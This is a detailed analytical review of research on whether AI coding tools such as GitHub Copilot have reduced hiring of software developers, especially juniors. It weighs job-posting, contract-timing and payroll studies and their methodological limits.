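Westby and colleagues reply in effect that changing an advertisement is quicker and cheaper than reorganizing a team. A manager who expects AI to take over simple coding can put off hiring a beginner without installing anything, and developers could use ChatGPT in a browser from the day it launched. This explanation is reasonable for 2023 as a whole, but less so for the first few months. If growing use of AI were the cause, the gap between junior and senior postings should have widened gradually as more developers adopted the tools.

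The main estimate also ends in October 2023, well before coding agents came into use, so it can't show whether agents have made juniors less attractive or easier to train. Senior roles make up a large share of the rebound in software postings since 2025, which suggests that demand for juniors hasn't yet recovered much.

### A different answer from the same database

Two other analyses of Lightcast postings found no sharper decline in junior postings than in senior ones. Liberty Street Economics' *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), from the New York Fed, compared junior and senior postings within occupations highly exposed to AI. The gap between them fluctuated from 2018 to 2025 without a clear trend. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that junior and senior postings in the most exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, and that junior postings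 stabilized sooner.

These analyses cover many occupations, so a decline specific to software could disappear in the average. They also define "junior" differently from Westby and colleagues, who use the years of experience the employer states. Both analyses use a label that Lightcast assigns to each posting, which according to Iscenko and Curto Millet draws on the job title and the description of the role.

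The two definitions can classify the same advertisement differently. Suppose a firm advertises for a "software engineer" with two years' experience, and a year later asks for four without changing the title or duties. Westby and colleagues would count one fewer junior posting and one more senior posting, while Lightcast's label might stay the same. Since nearly all of the increase in required experience was within job titles, this difference could explain much of the disagreement. Employers may have kept advertising the same kinds of jobs while asking for more years of experience or no longer stating a number.

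## Which other skills and tasks are gaining or losing weight?

Apart from AI skills, the skills that have increased most in US advertisements for software developers are project coordination and people management. Some of this increase may come from errors by the software used to analyse the advertisements. For security, cloud operations and programming languages, the figures mostly count specialist jobs rather than how often employers ask ordinary developers for these skills.

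| Skill or task | Repeated measurement | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Java, .NET, Android and iOS | US job titles on Indeed, early 2020 to early 2025 | Down more than 60%, compared with 49% for "software engineer" |
| Cloud and other IT operations | US postings for IT infrastructure, operations and support on Indeed, year to January 2026 | Down 13.5% |
| Security | Cybersecurity postings in the G7, year to early 2026 | Up 9.5% |
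| Coordinating projects | Tasks in US developer postings, 2015 to 2025 | Up sharply |
| Managing people | Work activities in US developer postings, 2015 to 2025 | Up from 13.7% to 17.5% |
| Problem solving | Chinese postings for all occupations, September 2021 to August 2023 | Up |
| Communication | One sample of postings, with no earlier one to compare | Unclear |
| Testing and software architecture | | Unclear |

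### Languages, security and cloud operations

The number of specialist jobs and the demand for those specialists' skills can move in opposite directions. If a bank stops advertising for a cloud engineer and instead asks for cloud skills in its ten developer postings, it advertises one fewer cloud job, but the skill appears in ten postings instead of one.

Job titles that name a language or platform have declined more than the general title "software engineer". Employers may care less which language an applicant knows, perhaps because a coding assistant can help with an unfamiliar one. They may also have moved "Java" from the title to the list of requirements. Westby and colleagues' table of junior skills doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because its large drop for .NET measures the share of .NET postings that were junior.

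Employers still ask for older technical skills in computing job advertisements. Meisenbacher and colleagues found that for much of 2015 to 2025, postings in computer occupations named database products more often than any other group of technology they compared, including AI.

A better series would track the share of developer postings that name each skill, using the same occupation code and skill list throughout. Lightcast's database could supply one, because the company regularly recodes its old postings.

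### Project work and management

Meisenbacher and colleagues tracked developers' tasks using a fixed list of more than 20,000 O\*NET task statements. Their data were 155 million advertisements from the National Labor Exchange, a US collection of online job openings. Their program matches sentences in the advertisements to the task statements in much the same way as their skill tool, but with a stricter similarity cutoff of 0.90.

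In 2015, "assign duties or responsibilities to project personnel" was not among the ten most common tasks in advertisements for software developers. By 2025, it made up 43.8 percent of the top ten. The share of advertisements that included it may differ, because one advertisement can contain several matched tasks or none. Managing people, a broader category, rose from 13.7 to 17.5 percent of developers' work activities, compared with a rise from 13.8 to 14.8 percent across all occupations.

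The rise in project management is open to doubt because the program wrongly found this task in the coffee-shop advertisement, which asked a barista to coach colleagues and work well with the team. If employers now use more of this language, the program will find more project management even if the jobs haven't changed. The researchers estimate that about 15 percent of all task matches are wrong, but they give no error rate for individual tasks.

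The rise in managing people isn't fully independent evidence, because O\*NET lists the project task under assigning work to employees, and the same false matches could inflate both figures. The growing share of senior postings would also raise the figure for managing people, even if the work in each job stayed the same.

AI is not an obvious cause of either trend. Meisenbacher and colleagues describe a gradual rise in project work, strongest after the pandemic, and suggest that flatter teams or more outsourcing may explain it.

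### Communication and problem solving

About three quarters of software engineering advertisements ask for communication skills. This estimate comes from *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (Azamnouri, Le and colleagues, 2026), which covers 500 postings for machine learning jobs and 500 for software engineering jobs from five continents. Two people and a language model labeled each posting, and the majority label was final.

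| Requirement | Machine learning postings | Software engineering postings |
|---|---|---|
| Any collaboration skill | 88.6% | 91.4% |
| Any communication skill | 72.2% | 76.2% |
| Teamwork and team practices | 25.0% | 41.2% |
| Presenting and explaining | 32.0% | 18.6% |
| Dealing with clients and other audiences | 33.0% | 23.6% |

The first two differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the other three are not. Software engineers mostly need to work well within their team, while machine learning engineers more often have to explain their work to outsiders. If companies hire more machine learning engineers and fewer ordinary developers, as Indeed's job titles suggest, this skill will appear more often in advertisements even if no employer changes the requirements for any job.

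The overall percentages are somewhat inflated because the researchers counted every posting for a leader or manager as requiring both skills, whether or not it mentioned them. The study also covers only one period, so it can't show whether demand has risen.

Trends based on keywords could mislead. A search for phrases such as "communication skills" and "team player" missed 32 percent of the software postings that asked for communication and 29 percent of those that asked for collaboration. The missed communication requirements were often written as duties, such as mentoring colleagues or explaining results. If employers replaced "strong communication skills" with "explain technical choices to clients", a keyword count would wrongly show a fall in demand for communication.

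Ji and colleagues (2023), whose study del Rio-Chanona and colleagues summarize, found that new postings on a large Chinese job site shifted after ChatGPT's release toward jobs that required creativity, problem solving, or research and development. Demand for documentation, image generation and design fell significantly. The study covered postings from September 2021 to August 2023 and used a regression discontinuity, which tests for a sudden jump at a particular date, in this case ChatGPT's release.

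This study is weak evidence about developers because it covers many occupations and the summary gives no effect sizes. China also abandoned its strict Covid controls about a week after ChatGPT's release, and OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so a sudden change in Chinese postings that winter could easily have come from the reopening.

Studies of online freelance platforms, where clients post single projects, give conflicting results for software work. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues review two of them. Demirci and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, postings for software and web development fell 21 percent relative to work that depends more on manual effort, but Qiao and colleagues found that freelance web developers completed more tasks and earned more. Both could be true if clients posted fewer but larger projects. Consistent with this, Demirci and colleagues found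 that the remaining projects in exposed fields were more complex and better paid.

Teutloff and colleagues sorted about 3 million freelance postings into finer categories. Demand for machine learning grew 24 percent and demand for chatbot development nearly tripled, while demand for writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 percent. Even in work that AI complements, clients wanted fewer novices. Freelance contracts are short and usually involve one person, so these markets probably react faster than ordinary employers.

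Popa, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Generative-AI and the transformation of workforce*, report falling mentions of "manual coding" and rising mentions of soft skills across many sectors. These trends deserve little weight because the study combines 12 public datasets with postings from an online service, and the mix of sources changes over time. For example, one dataset contains general US postings from 2019, and another contains business analyst jobs from 2024. The combined data would show a change even if employers had asked for the same skills in both years. "Manual coding" can also mean assigning billing codes to medical records, and one of the datasets consists of healthcare jobs.

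### Why employers leave skills out

Employers have limited space and attention, so they tend to list skills that distinguish one applicant from another. A skill can therefore disappear from advertisements because every serious applicant has it. For example, developers use version control, software that records each change to a program, almost every day. Suppose 60 of 100 developer advertisements listed it ten years ago and 40 do now, although all 100 employers use it. An applicant who had never used version control would be no better off than before.

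In the machine learning postings that Azamnouri and colleagues studied, communication appeared in 61.8 percent of mid-level postings, compared with at least 73.5 percent at every other level. They suggest that employers assume people in mid-career can already communicate. This is only their interpretation, and the difference between levels could be due to chance once they account for the number of comparisons they made.

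Comparing senior and junior job advertisements could help show why a skill is being mentioned less often. If employers have started to take the skill for granted, it should disappear first from senior advertisements and remain longer in junior ones, where they can assume less. If they no longer need it, it should disappear from both, along with the duties that require it. Employers could eventually take skill with AI tools for granted too, since they gain little by asking for experience with a coding agent once nearly every developer works with one.

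A skill's share of all the skills listed can also fall because employers add other skills, even if they want that skill as much as before. Suppose an advertisement lists Java and SQL, a language for querying databases, and the employer later adds three AI tools. Java's share of the skills listed falls from a half to a fifth, but the share of advertisements that name Java doesn't change. The National Labor Exchange figure for project coordination is a share of tasks, so its rise automatically lowers the shares of the other tasks in the top ten.

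### Different jobs or rewritten jobs

Employers have two ways to move away from work that AI does well. They can advertise for fewer web developers and more network technicians, or they can keep advertising for web developers but replace "write page templates" with "agree requirements with clients" in the job description. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) tried to separate the two across the US economy.

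The sample contains 9.4 million job postings, drawn from more than 188 million Lightcast postings from January 2021 to June 2025. It includes a random 5 percent of each occupation, industry and seniority group in each half-year, but leaves out groups with fewer than 20 postings.

A small Llama model then extracted three to ten tasks from each posting and matched each task to a specialized or common skill. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano scored each task on whether generative AI could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality of the work. A task scored 1 if an off-the-shelf tool could do this, 0.5 if it would take extra software built around the tool, and 0 otherwise. Tasks matched to specialized skills counted double.

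One posting for a technical consultant in a computing occupation had eight tasks. Seven were specialized and one was common, so the weights add up to 15. The model gave a score of 1 to tasks with a combined weight of 11, such as building web applications, and 0.5 to tasks with a combined weight of 4, such as developing AI agents to search company documents. The posting's AI exposure is therefore (11 + 0.5 × 4) / 15, or 0.87. A posting for a shop assistant scored less than 0.1.

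Average exposure fell slightly, from 0.404 before ChatGPT to 0.389 afterward. Wang and colleagues explained the change with a decomposition like the one for years of experience, but with a separate interaction term. From the third quarter of 2023, the shift to different jobs accounted for 52 percent of the change, rewriting the same jobs for 39.5 percent, and the interaction between the two for 8.5 percent.

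These shares are based on the size of each part, ignoring whether it raised or lowered exposure, so they are not quite shares of the fall. Suppose different jobs lower exposure by 0.010, rewriting lowers it by 0.008 and the interaction raises it by 0.002. Exposure falls by 0.016, but the three sizes add up to 0.020, so the shares are 50, 40 and 10 percent.

| Level of job | Postings in the sample | Different jobs | Rewritten jobs | Interaction |
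|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 0.66 million | 60.2% | 18.2% | 21.6% |
| Intermediate | 8.14 million | 47.7% | 45.0% | 7.3% |
| Senior | 0.58 million | 70.8% | 24.0% | 5.2% |
| All | 9.37 million | 52.0% | 39.5% | 8.5% |

Among junior jobs, the interaction between changes in tasks and changes in hiring was unusually large. Employers posted more of the junior jobs whose tasks had become less exposed to AI, and fewer of those whose tasks had become more exposed. Among senior jobs, most of the change in AI exposure came from employers advertising a different mix of jobs. That shift began in the second quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so something else must have started it.

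The junior and senior rows cover only 13 percent of the postings. Postings that don't make the level clear count as intermediate, which could easily include an advertisement for a "software engineer" with one year of experience.

The timing also fits poorly with an explanation based on AI. Exposure peaked in early 2022, and about two fifths of the drop from that peak to the third quarter of 2023 had happened by the end of 2022. Much of the rest came in that third quarter. Wang and colleagues note that AI tools for companies were arriving at about that time, though they don't claim that a particular product caused the change. ChatGPT Enterprise was available for only the last month of that quarter, so employers had little time to buy it and rewrite their advertisements. Exposure then recovered for a year before falling again.

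### What the study says about computing

Wang and colleagues found that web developers had an average exposure of 0.749, the fourth highest of any occupation, behind three kinds of writer. Exposure fell most in the most exposed third of occupations, and within that third it fell most in junior postings. Web developers are in that third, but so are editors and political scientists, and the paper doesn't report a separate split for computing jobs.

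The slump in software hiring probably contributed to the 52 percent. For example, if developers fell from 3 to 2 percent of all postings and jobs of average exposure replaced them, overall exposure would fall by 0.0036, about a quarter of the total change. This assumes an exposure of 0.75 for developers and an average of 0.39. The calculation would count this fall as a shift to different jobs even if higher interest rates had caused all of it. A further check that excludes shifts between industries gives similar results, but it would still include a fall in developer postings within an industry.

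The 39.5 percent figure is more relevant to how developers' work is changing because it compares postings in the same occupation, industry and level. Even within those groups, as with years of experience within a job title, the mix of jobs can change without any employer rewriting a job description.

### One AI model as the grader

Every exposure score depends on GPT-5-nano's ratings, and Wang and colleagues report no check by human raters. They show that their average scores by occupation closely match an earlier, widely used measure. This is good evidence that the model can distinguish a writer's work from a dishwasher's, but much weaker evidence that it can detect a small change in the same job over three years.

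If the model overrates coding tasks by the same amount every year, the error cancels out when researchers compare 2021 with 2025. Using one model for all years also keeps improvements in AI from affecting the trend.

Errors that depend on wording are more serious, because the wording of advertisements has changed. Meisenbacher and colleagues found that US advertisements became sharply easier to read in the months after November 2022, and those in the information sector changed faster than the national average. They suggest that recruiters had started using AI to write them. If ChatGPT describes the same duties in different words, the models may extract different tasks or grade them differently, and the job will appear to have changed even though its duties have not.

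Small scoring errors would be enough to produce the observed fall in average exposure. In a posting with ten equally weighted tasks, lowering one task's score from 1 to 0.5 reduces the posting's exposure by 0.05. If that happened in three of every ten postings, average exposure would fall by 0.015, the full observed change.

Models also differ widely as graders. Meisenbacher and colleagues asked three of them whether their program had matched sentences to the right skills. For matches with a similarity score of 0.87, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 93 percent, Llama 3.3 accepted 82 percent and GPT-4o mini accepted 44 percent. Of two people who reviewed a small sample, one accepted 87 percent of the matches and the other 56 percent.

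Azamnouri and colleagues found that a model can label one skill well and a similar one poorly. They measured agreement with human labels on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A small Llama 3.1 model, the same size and version as the one that extracted the tasks for the exposure study, scored above 0.7 for collaboration but about 0.4 for communication. A DeepSeek model did better on communication and worse on collaboration.

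A fairly easy check would make the exposure results more convincing. People could grade a few hundred tasks from each year without knowing the date, and a second model could grade the same tasks. Researchers could also have ChatGPT rewrite some advertisements from 2021 and then score both versions. The scores should match because the jobs are identical.

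## Are AI tools the cause of the change in hiring?

AI tools are probably one cause, at least of the fall in junior developer hiring at large firms, but they probably explain less than half of the slump in technical hiring since 2022. The best evidence comes from Raymond and Dillon, who used the timing of software contracts to separate the effect of GitHub Copilot from other changes in those years. Their estimates suggest that Copilot reduced junior hiring, but the margin of error is wide.

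### Why contract dates help

Firms that buy AI tools differ from firms that don't. All 5,414 firms in the study used GitHub to store and manage their code before Copilot went on sale to businesses in January 2023. The 62 percent that had bought Copilot by mid-2025 were larger, averaging 10,754 employees, compared with 4,218 at the rest. They had also hired faster in the 2021 boom and slowed more sharply in 2022.

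Comparing the buyers with the other firms before and after ChatGPT's release gives contradictory results. Technical hiring at the buyers fell about 10 percent relative to the other firms, but their technical workforce grew about 7 percent. The boom probably explains both results. Hiring fell from an unusually high level, while most of the people hired during the boom stayed.

To get around this, Raymond and Dillon used the timing of large firms' contract reviews. The legal, security and purchasing staff who must approve a coding assistant already meet GitHub's sales team about once a year to review the firm's existing contract. A firm with a review in February 2023 had an early chance to add Copilot, while one with a review in November had to wait or start a separate approval process.

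The researchers took each firm's review date from GitHub's records for December 2022, so no firm could have picked its date after the launch. In a typical month before their review, about 4 percent of firms without Copilot bought it. That rate jumped in the month of the review, and a year later the review had raised the share of firms with Copilot by 19 percentage points.

The paper then compared hiring at firms that had reached their review with hiring in the same months at firms still waiting for theirs. Higher interest rates and the end of the boom affected both groups, so their effects largely cancel out. Firms with early and late reviews had similar hiring rates, industries and shares of software engineers. Those with early reviews were larger, because GitHub's sales staff tended to sign the biggest customers early in the calendar year. However, allowing for separate trends by size and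 industry hardly changed the results.

### How 7.6 percent becomes 29 percent

Twelve months after a review, monthly technical hiring at reviewed firms was 7.6 percent lower than at firms still waiting for one. That is an average over all the reviewed firms. For most of them, the review didn't change whether they had Copilot, because they had already bought it or still didn't want it.

Suppose 100 firms each hire ten technical workers a quarter, or 1,000 in total. Their reviews lead 20 of them to buy Copilot sooner than they otherwise would have, and total hiring falls to 930. If the reviews affected hiring only through Copilot, the entire drop of 70 hires came from those 20 firms, whose hiring fell from 200 to 130, or 35 percent.

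Raymond and Dillon do this division in logarithms. In their quarterly data, a review changed the logarithm of technical hiring by −0.073 and raised the chance of having Copilot by 0.215. Dividing the first by the second gives −0.340, and e^−0.340 is 0.71, which means a fall of 29 percent. The 7.6 percent comes from the monthly data, where the same calculation gives a fall of 34 percent.

The table shows their results converted to percentages. The last column shows the range of effects that fit the data at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

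| Outcome, four quarters after a review | Effect of the review | Extra firms with Copilot (points) | Implied effect of buying Copilot | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All technical hires | −7% | 21.5 | −29% | −61% to +9% |
| Junior software engineers hired | −10% | 21.1 | −40% | −72% to +1% |
| Experienced software engineers hired | −3% | 21.1 | −15% | −56% to +64% |
| Systems and infrastructure engineers hired | +5% | 23.8 | +24% | −22% to +122% |
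| Technical staff leaving | +3% | 21.5 | +17% | −28% to +89% |

The ranges for the 29 percent figure and the 40 percent fall in junior hiring both include zero, though the second just barely does. The monthly 7.6 percent figure is statistically distinguishable from zero, so it is more certain that hiring fell after reviews than that it fell by any particular amount at the firms that bought Copilot.

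The study found no rise in departures and so no sign of layoffs, but it doesn't rule layoffs out. In the monthly data, a review could have raised departures by at most about 12 percent across all reviewed firms. The rise could have been much larger among firms that bought Copilot because of the review.

The number of technical staff barely changed, as would be expected from a drop in hiring of this size. The average firm had 823 technical workers and hired 17.7 a month, so a 7.6 percent drop means about 16 fewer hires a year, or 2 percent of the technical workforce.

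Firms also had 14 percent fewer open technical postings after a review, although this estimate is only borderline significant. Postings stayed up about as long as before. They should have stayed up longer if firms had been struggling to find people with AI skills, so it seems more likely that firms wanted fewer people.

### Juniors in coding jobs

To see which jobs were affected, the researchers used an AI model to estimate how much of each job consisted of writing, testing or explaining code, based on LinkedIn descriptions of jobs that began before Copilot's launch. The average was 47 percent for software engineers, 36 percent for application developers, 33 percent for data engineers and 22 percent for quality assurance engineers. It was lower for infrastructure, cybersecurity, systems and design engineers.

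Junior hiring fell in each of the four jobs with the most coding and rose in each of the other four, while experienced hiring showed no such pattern. Neither the amount of coding nor seniority alone was therefore enough to predict where hiring fell. Junior hiring relative to experienced hiring fell about 20 percent more in the coding-heavy jobs than in the others, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. This is firmer evidence than the 40 percent estimate for junior software engineers. It also counts against a general hiring freeze as the explanation, because a freeze would have hurt juniors in all eight jobs.

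Hiring of experienced software engineers is described as "steady" because no change was detected. The estimate is a 15 percent fall, but the data are consistent with anything from a large fall to a large rise.

Juniors can lose out even though experiments often find that novices gain the most speed from AI tools. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) explain how in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*. Suppose a team has 100 small bugs to fix each month and a junior can fix 20, so it needs five juniors. If an AI assistant lets each junior fix 25, the team needs four. It needs fewer still if the assistant fixes some bugs on its own. The firm could instead need more juniors if cheaper bug fixing led it to take on much more work, a possibility their model leaves out.

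Raymond and Dillon add that juniors often get coding tasks that someone else can specify and check. Experienced engineers also design systems and take responsibility for the result, so the coding part of their jobs is harder to hand over separately.

### Who got hired

Experienced software engineers hired in the third and fourth quarters after a review had held their bachelor's degree for 1.28 years longer, on average, and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a master's degree or doctorate. Firms also recruited about 13 percent fewer experienced engineers from outside, but the number of jobs they filled internally showed no detectable change.

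The direction of these changes is more believable than their size. They are averages over all reviewed firms, but reviews had led only about a fifth of those firms to buy Copilot by then. If those buyers account for the whole change, the average time since degree among their experienced hires must have risen by almost seven years. Experienced engineers at these firms had previously averaged 8.7 years since their degree, so the true effect is probably smaller, or something other than Copilot contributed. Degree dates are also missing from about half of the job records.

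Junior hires' experience and education did not detectably change. The estimate is almost exactly zero, but its margin of error is about 0.8 years either way, so it does not rule out an increase like the one in the advertisements that Westby and colleagues studied. Average required experience in those advertisements rose by about four months, mostly within the same job titles.

The two studies also make different comparisons. Westby and colleagues make a before-and-after comparison, so a glut of applicants in 2023 could have raised the requirements without Copilot being the reason. The Copilot study compares firms in the same months, which removes any change that all of them share.

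The studies also define "junior" differently. Westby and colleagues use the term for advertisements that specify three years of experience or less, while junior software engineers in the Copilot study averaged 4.8 years since their degree. Revelio assigns seniority using a person's age and work history as well as the job title. If a firm hires someone with eight years' experience instead of someone with one year's for the same work, Revelio may count one fewer junior hire and one more experienced hire, even if the average experience of the remaining juniors doesn't rise.

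Finally, employers may have asked for more experience without getting it.

### Could the reviews themselves have reduced hiring?

The method depends on the assumption that contract reviews affect hiring only through Copilot. That assumption would be wrong if, for example, firms reviewed their contracts at the same time as they set budgets and cut jobs.

Raymond and Dillon tested this by pretending that each review had happened a year earlier, before businesses could buy Copilot. They found no detectable effect on hiring. The test is limited because they could follow hiring for only two quarters, and the main estimates are for the fourth. By the second quarter, technical hiring had fallen about 3 percent after the pretend reviews and 5 percent after the real ones, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. The test is more reassuring for junior software engineers, whose hiring didn't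 fall at all after the pretend reviews.

The researchers also looked at accountants, whom almost all the firms employ. A broad hiring freeze or a purchase of general office AI should have affected accountants too, but hiring of accountants did not fall after reviews.

Firms also did not seem to be moving the work abroad. Among firms with staff in India, technical hiring fell slightly more there than in their home countries, although the estimate for India is very imprecise.

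### Copilot's share of the slump

Between 2022 and 2024, average technical hiring per firm fell 29 percent, from 55.3 to 39.2 people a quarter. The estimated effect of buying Copilot is also a 29 percent fall, but the match is a coincidence. Many firms had not bought Copilot, and monthly hiring also fell at firms that never bought it, from 2.7 to 1.8 percent of staff.

The researchers estimate Copilot's share of the lost hires under three assumptions.

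| Assumption | Hires lost to Copilot per firm and quarter | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm had only the average effect of a review | 1.7 | 10% |
| Only firms that bought because of a review cut hiring | about 3 | 19% |
| Every buyer cut hiring as much as those firms did | 8.1 | 51% |

The last assumption is doubtful. Firms that bought Copilot early without waiting for a review may have cut hiring less because they wanted to build more software. They could also have cut it more, so 51 percent isn't a strict maximum. All three figures also depend on uncertain hiring estimates. Still, given this calculation, it is hard to attribute most of the decline at these firms to Copilot.

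### Firms that recruit people to introduce AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger looked at a much larger and more varied group of employers and covered all occupations. Their study, last revised in May 2026, uses Revelio's résumés and job postings for about 281,000 US firms. They couldn't see which firms had bought AI tools, so they searched for firms that had advertised for someone to introduce generative AI into the firm's own work. Of 199 million postings, about 603,000 contained a relevant keyword, and a language model classified 131,845 of those as ads for such a job. These came from 10,433 firms, which the researchers call adopters.

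Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. From the first quarter of 2023, junior employment fell at adopters relative to other firms, and the gap reached about 9 percent after six quarters. Senior employment kept growing faster at adopters than at other firms, as it had for years. Comparing juniors with seniors within the same firm also gives a gap of about 9 percent, even after allowing for separate trends for juniors and seniors in each broad industry.

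As in the Copilot study, the main cause was slower hiring. Adopters hired about four fewer juniors per quarter than they would have if they had followed the other firms. The paper reports this as a fall of about 80 percent, but that figure is misleading because it divides by an average of 5.06 junior hires that seems to cover all firms. Adopters are much larger and hired about 15 juniors per quarter, so the fall was closer to 25 percent. Fewer juniors also left these firms, which offset part of the drop in hiring.

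A smaller analysis covers the tasks in 355,013 postings from 1,000 firms. After ChatGPT's release, tasks that AI can do became less common in junior postings at firms that adopted AI, compared with junior postings at other firms. Senior postings did not show the same relative decline. The result for juniors alone is only marginally significant. The analysis found no sign that juniors were taking over work that seniors used to do.

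The main weakness is that firms chose to become adopters. A firm was also counted as an adopter for the whole period, no matter when it first advertised for such a job. Only about 30 firms a month placed their first such advert before 2023, so roughly one adopter in twenty had done so by the time the gap opened. Something else about these firms could have made them stop hiring juniors in early 2023.

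Hosseini and Lichtinger partly answer this by tracking junior employment at each firm before and after its first such advertisement. Junior employment was steady for the two years before the advertisement, began to fall about two quarters after it, and was 8 percent lower after eight quarters. This timing is better evidence that AI played a part. But the data end in early 2025, so only firms that first advertised by early 2023 could be followed for eight quarters.

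The study complements the Copilot evidence by covering smaller firms. It leaves out roughly the 800 largest employers, and its adopters averaged 546 employees. It reaches a similar conclusion, but with a weaker method.

### Young workers on company payrolls

The most recent data come from the August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, a widely discussed payroll study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). It uses ADP's records for millions of US workers through June 2026, so it covers more than a year after Claude Code's release. The researchers rank occupations by AI exposure and compare the two most exposed fifths with the other three.

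From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the researchers found no widespread job losses across the economy.

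The gap was 15 percent in July 2025 and has widened since, mainly through reduced hiring. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people tend to use AI to do a task for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people use it more to support their own work.

In their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers call these "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates". The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computing occupations, so the software bust alone can't have produced it. But because that result excludes computing occupations, it is little evidence of how much AI has affected software developers in particular.

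The revision also weakens one of the study's best arguments, that the decline among young workers in exposed jobs wasn't simply due to their companies cutting back on everyone. The November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* accounted for changes that affected a whole firm and still found a relative decline of 16 percent. With improved data, such estimates still show a decline but depend more on the choice of method.

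Education also makes it hard to isolate the effect of AI. Jobs more exposed to AI tend to employ more graduates, so a bad market for all graduates would look like an effect of AI. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education. It is also larger in their ADP sample than in national surveys, but this difference is concentrated in education, health care and public administration, so it may matter less for software.

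### The decline that began before ChatGPT

The simplest objection to blaming AI is that hiring began to fall too early. Iscenko and Curto Millet make this argument about entry-level jobs, noting that postings in occupations exposed to AI had been falling since spring 2022. Data from studies that do find an effect of AI support this timing. At the firms in the Copilot study, technical hiring rose from 2.5 to 3.0 percent of staff a month during 2021 and began falling in March 2022, ten months before businesses could buy Copilot. In the résumé data, average junior employment stopped growing in mid-2022 while senior employment continued to rise.

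This objection is strong against any study that compares only the periods before and after ChatGPT. It is much weaker against the Copilot study, because both groups of firms were already in the slump and differed in when their contracts came up for review.

The payroll study falls in between, accepting that some of the differences between more and less exposed young workers began before generative AI was widely used. Tucker (2026), a US Census Bureau study based on government data, found that early-career hiring in exposed industries fell right after ChatGPT's release. But Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), which publishes monthly updates to the payroll study, notes that after adjustment some of these trends may also have begun earlier.

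Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that by November 2022, young workers in exposed jobs had only returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to other workers. The later fall took them below that position, so it wasn't just the end of a pandemic boom. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers account for how sensitive jobs are to rates. "Whatever it is, it's not going away," Brynjolfsson told Fortune. That fits the data, but the gap could last for reasons other than AI.

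Hosseini and Lichtinger also tested the interest-rate explanation using unexpected changes in monetary policy between 2015 and 2021. They found that adopters did not cut junior jobs more than other firms after rates rose unexpectedly. This is useful evidence, but rates did not rise as steeply in those years as they did from 2022.

The same question about timing applies to their results as to those of Westby and colleagues, because the gap opened within months of ChatGPT's release. They too point to employers' expectations, and add that leaving a job unfilled is cheaper than laying someone off later. Mentions of AI in companies' calls with investors tripled by the second quarter of 2023. They acknowledge that they can't test this explanation directly. If it's right, some of the decline could reverse where employers expected too much of AI.

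Hiring changed more slowly in the Copilot study, starting to fall about five months after a review, which gave firms time to buy the tool and roll it out to staff. The delay makes the fall look more like a response to using Copilot than to news about AI, although expectations could still have played a part.

### Studies that find little or no effect

Some studies have found that AI has had little or no effect on employment or earnings. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys about AI use to employment records and found no effect on workers' earnings or hours. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe the effects there as smaller than 1 percent. In the United States, Hosseini and Lichtinger cite three analyses that found weak effects or none. Chandar, who also co-wrote the payroll study, and the Financial Times each found no systematic difference in employment between more and less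 exposed occupations in the government's monthly household survey. Eckhardt and Goldschlag compared unemployment using five measures of exposure and found significant differences with only two of them, and those differences were small.

These results are good evidence against large, general job losses, but weaker evidence against a fall in junior hiring. Earnings and hours are measured for people who already have jobs, so they would change little if employers responded to AI by recruiting fewer beginners. A study of total employment could also miss the effect. Even at the firms in the Copilot study, the technical workforce was only 1.6 percent smaller one year after a review, a statistically undetectable change. Household surveys also include far fewer young developers than ADP's payrolls.

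More narrowly focused studies do find differences. Using the same household survey, Crane and Soto found that employment growth among coders was about 3 percentage points lower after ChatGPT's release than before, after allowing for changes in the industries that employ them. Some of this slowdown could still be a correction after the boom, if firms had hired too many coders in particular.

Lodefalk and colleagues (2026) compared workers within the same employers in Sweden. After ChatGPT's release, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 5.5 percent in occupations highly exposed to AI relative to less exposed ones, while employment of people over 50 rose slightly. Because the comparison is within employers, the pattern is less likely to be explained by some firms doing worse than others. However, the findings aren't specific to software and don't show which employers were using AI.

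### Large firms and an early tool

The Copilot study is the strongest of these on cause and effect, but the average firm in it was 47 years old and had more than 8,000 employees. A startup may respond to cheaper coding by building more products and hiring more developers. The main estimate also applies only to firms that bought Copilot because a review made it easier. Firms that would have bought it anyway may have responded differently.

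The hiring data end in June 2025, when Copilot mainly suggested code and answered questions. Anthropic offered Claude Code to business customers that August, and Cursor, another AI coding tool, launched its enterprise version in October. Coding agents could replace more junior work, start to replace experienced engineers, or make beginners productive enough to be worth hiring. The study can't show which, and it ends too early to explain the rebound in software postings, which mostly came later.

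Dillon works at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft owns GitHub, which sells Copilot and supplied the purchase records. Raymond has also received a Microsoft Research fellowship. It isn't clear which result would suit Microsoft, since a tool that reduces hiring may appeal to customers but draw criticism from developers and politicians. The larger problem is that other researchers can't repeat the analysis without GitHub's internal records.

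The Copilot study measures only the change in hiring at firms that buy Copilot. The change across the whole economy may be different. Suppose those firms hire 100 fewer junior developers. If smaller companies hire 70 of those people, only 30 junior jobs have disappeared. But if the firms that buy Copilot also take customers from their competitors, and those competitors then hire 50 fewer juniors, the total loss is 80.

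## What do employers say they need?

Most employers surveyed say that AI is leading them to add staff or has not changed how many people they employ. They report shortages of people who can secure AI systems and keep them running. Many say they would rather train their own staff for that work than recruit.
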